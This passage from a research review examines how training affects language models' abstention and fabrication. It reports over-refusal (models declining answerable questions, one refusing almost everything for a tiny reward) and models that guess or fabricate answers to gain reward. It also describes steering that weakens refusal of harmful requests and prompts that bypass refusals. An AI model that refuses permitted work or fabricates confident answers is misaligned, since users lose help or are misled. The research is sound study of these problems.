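| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
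| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as an average drop of 24%, which matches the average fall in percentage points. In relative terms, the models abstained about 35% less often. The drop also appeared on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their reasoning. This guessing is the clearest example in these comparisons of training increasing fabrication.

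But the two versions differ in more than their weights, because only one reasons at length before answering. To test the effect of reasoning length separately, Kirichenko and colleagues varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, accuracy rose, while abstention recall stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend. On the science questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

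Thakur and colleagues ran a larger test on 13 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. When the models had no documents to consult, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. The drop was significant in eight models, and no model showed a significant rise. About 55% of the lost abstentions became denials that the item asked about existed, and the rest became attempted answers. When the models had documents, correct abstention fell by only 0.9 points on average.

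The weights were the same in each pair, so training cannot explain these falls. Some of the 24-point drop in *AbstentionBench* may likewise come from the reasoning rather than the training. The earlier experiments on efficient reasoning cannot settle this, because they also rewarded abstaining. Instructions that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, so the training had not completely removed the ability to abstain.

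### Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a set of mathematics problems that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and tested models on them before and after standard reinforcement learning. Refusals fell by more than 80% in some cases, and the models confidently answered problems that had no answer. The earlier calculation predicts this result when "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake.

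The researchers then repeated the training with unanswerable mathematics problems making up 10% of the data. This restored much of the lost refusal behaviour and only slightly reduced accuracy on solvable problems. It also improved the models' handling of unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problem and of factual questions, which counts against the claim that abstention training raises fabrication elsewhere. Because the researchers changed the mix of problems, this is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of finished checkpoints.

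Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used the same problems to train Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. One problem gives enough information to find *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without ever defining *y*. They first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 worked examples of answering and abstaining, then used reinforcement learning with about 30% unanswerable problems. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

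| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly identified | −1 | 1 |

On an answerable problem, abstaining is worse than being wrong. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability *u* that a problem is unanswerable, and a probability *p* of solving it if it is answerable. If the model can identify what is missing, abstaining pays when

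*u* − (1 − *u*) > (1 − *u*)*p*.

For *p* = 0.5, *u* must exceed 0.6. When the model assigns probability 1 to an answer existing, its best policy is to guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The scheme therefore trains a model to recognise unanswerable problems, which is different from recognising answerable problems it is likely to get wrong.

The next table gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions. The first four columns of figures cover answerable questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published figures, so they include any response the researchers could not score as right or as an abstention.

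| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 39.9% | 9.4% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 34.4% | 59.2% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% | 51.9% |
| Full training, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 32.2% | 4.4% |
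| Full training | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 28.1% | 68.1% |
| Full training, no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 82.4% |

The fully trained model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model, and declined far more of the unanswerable questions. The comparison between versions trained with and without unanswerable questions comes closest to a controlled test of abstention training. Including those questions lowered the rate of wrong answers by 9.6 points and the rate of right answers by 10.3 points. About half of the lost answers were therefore wrong, compared with about a third if the model had abstained at random, so it showed some skill at choosing which questions to decline.

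Comparing the trained model with the original overstates the effect of training, because five worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. The trained model's abstention rate was about nine percentage points higher than that, and it also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Liang and colleagues also used two benchmarks kept out of training. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Accuracy on its answerable questions barely changed, and wrong answers fell from 31.8% to 29.9%. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Fabrication did not rise on these other kinds of question, but neither benchmark asks for a long factual response.

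### A small reward for refusing

A reward for abstaining can also have very bad results. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026, *To Answer or to Abstain*) trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as a search agent, a model that looks up information in several steps before it answers. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Some runs started with reinforcement learning, while others had SFT first, on 5,000 examples of successful searching. The table gives averages over three sets of questions. The shares of wrong answers are again calculated by subtraction.

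| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Original model | 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Original model | 0.2 | 0% | 7.9% | 92.1% | 100% |
| After SFT | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 44.1% |
| After SFT | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 35.1% |
| After SFT | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
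| After SFT | 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 25.3% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model that had no SFT refused almost everything. The best policy under that reward is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%, and a model trained without the reward was correct about half the time. The scoring rule alone therefore can't explain the near-total refusal, which also depends on how training arrives at a policy.

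Zhang, Fan and colleagues blame the difference in difficulty, since refusing is much easier than carrying out a search. The training algorithm probably made this worse. It generates a group of attempts at each question and adjusts the model according to each attempt's relative score:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a hypothetical group of seven wrong answers and one refusal worth 0.05, the refusal's advantage is about 2.65. A right answer worth 1 point in place of the refusal would have the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. So when a model rarely succeeds, a tiny reward for refusing reinforces refusing as strongly as a full reward reinforces a right answer. A model that has already learned to search will more often have a right answer in the group, which lowers the refusal's advantage.

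With a reward of 0.2, every answer the model still attempted was wrong, yet its overall error rate fell from 49.0% to 7.9% because it attempted so few.

After SFT, larger rewards lowered both error rates and also the number of right answers. The researchers' own method improved on this by giving each question a different reward. If *p* is the model's earlier success rate on a question, raised to at least 0.05, the starting reward for abstaining is

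1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a setting that controls how strongly the scheme encourages answering. With γ at 0.2, the reward is 0.45 for a question that the model almost never gets right and 0.13 for one that it gets right half the time. The method lowers these rewards when the model abstains more than expected and raises them when it abstains less. After SFT, it produced 52.9% right answers, 27.9% wrong ones and 19.2% abstentions. That is four points more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with about as many wrong ones.

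Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried mixing in unanswerable questions, which had worked for Song and colleagues. In models without SFT, abstention on the test questions reached 6.0% when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and 52.2% when 30% were. In models that had SFT first, abstention never exceeded 1.8%. These models almost never abstained before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen responses that a model already gives sometimes. Making 10% of the training questions unanswerable therefore won't work for every model.

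### Fewer answers, and some worse ones

Thakur and colleagues tested three publicly available models that other researchers had tuned to abstain. Their *DeclineCraft* benchmark has 700 answerable questions about *Minecraft* and 300 that depend on later additions to the game. Each model received five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki.

Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had been preference-trained to answer only from supplied documents and otherwise abstain. The table compares them with the Qwen 2.5 models they came from. Accuracy counts a partly correct answer as half right and an abstention as zero. The attempt rates for the Qwen models and all the error rates are calculated from the published figures.

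| | Original 3B | Trust-Align 3B | Original 7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Answerable questions attempted | 97.6% | 43.6% | 95.7% | 42.7% |
| Accuracy, answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Overall error rate, answerable questions | 48.5% | 20.9% | 37.8% | 18.2% |
| Error rate among attempts, answerable questions | 49.7% | 47.8% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
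| Error rate among attempts, all 1,000 questions | 61% | 53% | 49% | 48% |

On answerable questions, the error rate among attempts fell by about two percentage points in the smaller model and rose by about three in the larger one. The rate fell in both models in the last row, which also includes the unanswerable questions and counts any response to them other than a proper abstention as an error. A few guesses about the new items may have been right, which would make these figures slightly too high. The overall error rate more than halved in every case.

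This improvement came with over-refusal. Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions. It was trained to abstain when the documents lacked the answer, but the search had failed to supply the relevant passage for only about 63 of the 700 questions, so most of the 395 refusals were mistakes even under that rule.

The published figures also suggest that training made the models less accurate on the questions they still attempted, which the error rates don't show. The original model scored 57.9% over all 700 answerable questions and 52.4% on the 401 that Trust-Align 7B declined, so it must have scored about 65% on the other 299. Trust-Align 7B attempted those 299 and scored only 57.4%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives a fall from about 57% to 52.2%. Thakur and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as the originals on the questions they attempted, but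 this is true of the averages only because the trained models attempted an easier selection of questions.

This is some of the best evidence that a model tuned to abstain can get worse at questions it still answers, but it is not conclusive. The smaller gap could be chance, and some of the lost marks may be for incomplete answers rather than false ones. Damaged recall is probably not the cause, since the wiki passages usually contained the answer. Trust-Align's training changed both how the model uses documents and when it abstains, so comparing the finished models cannot show that the change in abstention made the answers worse.

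The third model, Abstain-R1, abstained correctly on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues ran it with the prompt its developers had used in training. With that prompt, the original model abstained correctly on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones, so the prompt accounts for most of the change. Abstain-R1 got about 39% of the answerable questions it attempted wrong, compared with 49.7% for the original model under the standard prompt. It is unclear how much of that improvement would remain if both models had used the same prompt.

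None of the three models clearly achieved a better trade-off than untuned models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate while attempting more of the answerable questions (78.7%).

### Successive frontier models

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish checkpoints, but they do publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests before release. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

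If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the increases in right and wrong answers must have been almost equal. An invented example shows how differently the measures would describe such a change:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Overall error rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Newer model | 66 | 17 | 17 | 49 | 17% | 20.5% |

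The net score hardly changes, while the number of false answers rises by 70%. A developer who tracked only the net score would miss most of the increase in guessing.

The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 fits the pattern in the smaller models, where less abstention usually comes with more false answers. But it is weak evidence about the effects of any particular training, because the two models may differ in many ways. Anthropic's broader statement that hallucination was markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6 is even harder to interpret, because it could mean better knowledge, fewer guesses or both.

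The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that the model was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. So one kind of fabrication became rarer in this release while wrong answers to factual questions became more common, and a single hallucination score would have hidden both changes.

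## Measurements inside fine-tuned models

Two models can abstain equally often for different reasons. One may detect that it lacks the answer, while the other has only learned to say "I don't know" when certain words appear, as the fine-tuned robot model apparently had. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by measuring a model's internal activity.

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the prompt as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers. The last token's hidden state matters most here because the model uses it to predict the first word of its answer.

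A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total separates right answers from wrong ones, the hidden state contains information about which is which. This is a correlation, and the model may not use the information. For example, a model fine-tuned by Shi, Wang and colleagues answered questions that probes could identify as unanswerable.

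Steering is an intervention. It changes the hidden state while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *m* × **r**

Here **r** is a direction, usually the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of prompts, and *m* is the strength of the push. If the push makes a model abstain more, that shows the direction affects abstention, but not that fine-tuning moves a model in this direction. Evidence about spillover therefore also requires comparing a model before and after training.

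### Errors that resemble right answers

Abstention training can address the cause of fabrication only if the model's internal states differ between its false answers and its true ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a difference for some errors and hardly any for others. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates.

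They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt, and recorded how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated. A model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago, for instance, may give Chicago as his birthplace. They called the other errors unassociated, because the model was producing a plausible name or date with little reference to the person. (The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many right answers also fall below their own average.)

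Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed people, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one type of error. Each training set paired 1,000 questions that had produced that type of error with refusals, and kept the model's own answers to 1,000 questions it got right. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. The latter rate was about the same as the 29.5% for questions it used to answer correctly. Training on associated errors worked poorly even for that type. Llama refused 33% of questions that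 had produced associated errors and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

The spread of the hidden states may explain this. When the model has strong associations with a name, its middle layers add information specific to that person to the last token's hidden state, which makes the states for different people less similar. By layer 25, the average similarity between states was about 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For unassociated errors, the layers add little information about the person, so the states depend more on the prompt's wording and their average similarity was higher, at about 0.5.

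Unassociated errors thus form a cluster that a model can learn to refuse, while associated errors are scattered among the right answers and have no obvious feature in common. Probes also had trouble telling associated errors from right answers. The best probe ranked an unassociated error as more suspect than a right answer 93% of the time, but did so for an associated error only 69% of the time, where random ranking gives 50%.

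The refusal tuning was an intervention, but the explanation for its results rests on a correlation, because Cheang and colleagues did not alter the spread of the internal states to see whether refusals changed. They also tested only the kinds of question used in training and counted refusals rather than new false answers. The results therefore measure how completely abstention training works on its target questions. They do not measure whether it increases fabrication elsewhere.

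The refusal rates suggest which errors remain after training to abstain. Suppose they applied to all of Llama's answers, and the model kept its old answer wherever it did not refuse. Its overall error rate would fall from 71% to 19%, while the associated share of its errors would rise from 16% to 43%. Users would see far fewer false answers, but a larger share of them would be confident mistakes about well-known people. That could look like a new kind of fabrication, even though the model made all of those mistakes before training.

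### Where a model chooses between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer and questions whose answers were missing from a supplied text.

The first measurement, the commit-abstain margin, reduces the choice between answering and abstaining to one number. A model gives every possible next word a score. The margin is the highest score among words that begin an answer minus the highest among 17 words that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear", so a positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.

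Each attention head and each feed-forward layer adds to or subtracts from the margin. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each one, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), without changing the model's weights. They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with a pressure pushing every dial up and once with a pressure pushing every dial down. They called components commitment-promoting if they stayed on despite the downward pressure, and abstention-promoting if they stayed off despite the upward pressure. Together these made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components.

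The names are misleading because the method compares a component's contributions to the two types of question, regardless of whether they favour answering. In the paper's example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it favours answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that subtracts from the margin only on unanswerable questions counts as commitment-promoting, although this is what a model needs to abstain well.

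This probably explains a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The models also became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and removing the same number of random components did less harm.

The researchers also multiplied the output of each group. The averages below come from the results for the ten models.

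| Strength | False abstentions, commitment-promoting group amplified | False answers, abstention-promoting group amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 times | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 times | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 100 times | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.8% | 26.3% |

(The first column of results is a share of answerable questions and the second a share of unanswerable ones.)

Amplifying the abstention-promoting components threefold cut false answers by a third but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Most of the benefit disappeared with stronger amplification. At 1,000 times, seven of the ten models had returned to within one percentage point of their original rate of false answers, and only the two Gemma models kept improving.

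Nguyen and colleagues infer that a model builds up a commitment to answer in its earlier layers and that later abstention signals are too weak to overturn it. The plateau is weak evidence for this, given the labelling problem and how far such amplification takes a model from normal operation. The running total of the layers' contributions is better evidence. It favoured answering through the first 80% of layers, both when the model wrongly answered and when it rightly abstained. When the model abstained, the total dropped sharply after that point.

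The components do contain information that helps in deciding whether to answer or abstain. A small separate classifier using their contributions chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A classifier using random components did no better than the margins.

These experiments intervened on finished models without fine-tuning them, so they don't test spillover. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) does compare training stages, using three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, one after SFT and one after reinforcement learning alone. It decodes each layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer, to see which word is most probable at that point. Adding "Unknown" to the listed options raised that word's probability in the later layers, and the effect came mainly from SFT.

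Some of these abstentions replaced answers the model would have got right. Inside the model, the questions involved looked almost identical to ones it got wrong anyway. SFT may therefore have taught the model a late override that depends little on what it knows. That would explain false "I don't know" answers, but the comparison is correlational and gives no reason to expect more false claims elsewhere.

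### Components shared by refusal and fabrication

Training a model to refuse could make it fabricate more if refusing and fabricating depend on the same components. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report such an overlap in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They studied refusals of harmful requests, not admissions of ignorance.

The researchers trained a very small set of added weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to find a direction for false answers. They then steered the model along that direction and measured its accuracy and how often it complied with harmful requests from AdvBench.

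| Steering | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Towards false answers, strength 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Away from false answers, strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Away from false answers, strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| Away from false answers, strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. They called a head a hallucination head if it made a false answer more likely relative to the true one, and a refusal head if it made a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer. The two groups overlapped. Switching off the 20 most important shared heads made the model comply with many more harmful requests.

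That intervention shows that the shared heads support refusal, but not that they cause fabrication when a model refuses more. Most of the steering results show that increasing accuracy weakens refusal. The claim about refusal training is that strengthening refusal reduces accuracy, and the only evidence for that is the small change in the first row. The overlap may also be overstated, because to identify refusal heads the researchers chose 157 harmful prompts that the model had stopped refusing when steered away from false answers.

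Their fine-tuning experiment points away from a necessary trade-off. They trained the model on common-sense questions, and in one version they removed from each training step the part that would have altered refusal:

adjusted step = original step − its projection onto the refusal directions

Ordinary LoRA training lowered the multiple-choice TruthfulQA score from 34.8% to 33.2%. Training that protected refusal raised it to 36.5% and also reduced compliance with harmful requests (0.6% against 2.9%). The TruthfulQA pattern was the same for Qwen 2.5 7B. In these runs, stronger refusal went with slightly fewer errors, though protecting existing refusals is different from teaching new ones.

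In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite relationship between fabrication and refusal. They compared neuron activity when six models answered trivia questions correctly and incorrectly, then selected the neurons that best predicted errors, usually less than 0.1% of the total. A classifier using these neurons identified wrong answers with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for one using the same number of random neurons.

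Gao and colleagues then scaled the activity of these neurons between zero and three times its normal level. As the level rose, models generally accepted more false premises, gave up more correct answers when a user objected, and complied with more harmful instructions. Turning down the neurons linked to fabrication therefore strengthened refusal, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' steering against false answers weakened it. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different sources of error (trivia and popular misconceptions) and changed different parts of the models. Together, they show that there is no fixed trade-off between refusing and fabricating.

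The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, before any instruction training. This is a correlation, but it suggests that part of the mechanism behind fabrication predates the training that people blame for it.

Abstention and refusal seem to share a component inside the model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found directions for three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They built each direction from 64 pairs of prompts that differed in little besides whether the reason to decline was present, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Steering Qwen3-4B with any one direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons. Random directions had no effect.

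Itai and colleagues did no fine-tuning and counted abstentions, not false claims. If fine-tuning does move a model along the shared component, training it to say "I don't know" should also make it decline other things, which is over-refusal rather than fabrication. Training a model to decline less, for instance to stop it turning down harmless requests, is more worrying because it could also make the model guess more.

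### What fine-tuning does to hidden states

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors directly measured how a model's hidden states shift during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, found by comparing the hidden states under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. Fine-tuning on answers with mistakes in a narrow field, such as mathematics or medicine, could move a model along the direction for hallucination, and models that moved further fabricated more. Steering during training limited the change, which is evidence that the shift causes the fabrication. Narrow training can therefore increase fabrication on unrelated questions. But the training answers were false, and none of the training sets taught a model to abstain or to be brief.

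*SEAT* reports that training on new facts made a model stop abstaining. Before that training, the hidden states of Llama 3 8B Instruct clearly separated common facts from questions about invented people and things. The paper proposes freezing most of the model's parameters to limit how far those states shift.

Refusal training appears to leave stored facts in place. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes on base models, which had never learned to refuse, to predict their answers to questions about people and other subjects. It then applied the same probes to the instruction-tuned versions. For many attributes, the predictions correlated with the answers those models gave when a prompt bypassed their refusals. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Jin and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank results and is further evidence that refusal training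 does not damage recall.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

Another way to look for the cause is to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

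influence = −(∇*f*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇L

Here *f* measures how likely the model is to give the desired abstentions on 300 test questions, and L is the loss on the training example. The gradients ∇*f* and ∇L show how each changes with the model's weights. **H** describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the weights would move. A positive score predicts that the example encourages abstention, and a negative score predicts that the example discourages it.

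In one example with a negative score, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know". The training answer was a vague comparison rather than an admission of ignorance.

An influence score is a prediction, so Luo and colleagues tested it by changing the data and retraining. They took the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores and deleted them, counted them twice, or rewrote only their answers. Each run started from the same base model and used the same order of examples. Deleting and double-counting had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting answers as abstentions reliably increased abstention, and rewriting them to avoid abstaining reduced it.

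The blind-guess account may explain this. Suppose that of 100 unanswerable training questions, 10 have "I don't know" as their target and 90 have a bluff. Deleting 20 of the bluffs raises the share of abstentions from 10% to only 12.5%, while rewriting them as "I don't know" raises it to 30%.

The next table shows the effect of rewriting the answers that most discouraged abstention as abstentions. The random version rewrote the same number of randomly chosen examples.

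| Model | Abstained when it should: original | Random rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Abstentions that were correct: original → targeted | Correct decisions overall: original → targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 66.3% → 61.7% | 63.6% → 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 74.6% → 63.8% | 69.1% → 68.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 72.5% → 71.7% | 66.8% → 68.2% |
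| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 77.0% → 67.7% | 70.1% → 70.0% |

Three of the models abstained much more often on unanswerable questions, but they also declined more answerable ones, so their overall decisions were no better. Luo and colleagues nevertheless call this over-refusal minor.

The extra abstention was largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types used to select the examples. It was much smaller for subjective questions and those with missing details. This fits the prediction that abstention transfers to questions a model treats as similar.

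Luo and colleagues' study comes closest to a test of spillover among studies that look for causes within training, because it changes only the answers to a small set of questions and includes a random control. They found no consistent loss of general ability after changing the answers. They didn't check whether the models stated more falsehoods in biographies or other long responses, though they could have tested this with the same retrained models.

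Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. Rewriting the most influential answers as refusals raised the model's score for resisting one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, and rewriting them as compliant answers lowered it to 0.33. The researchers also report over-refusal, based on a fall from 0.52 to 0.25 after the refusal rewrites on XSTest, a test that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But the XSTest score fell just as far after the compliant rewrites, so over-refusal cannot fully explain the drop.
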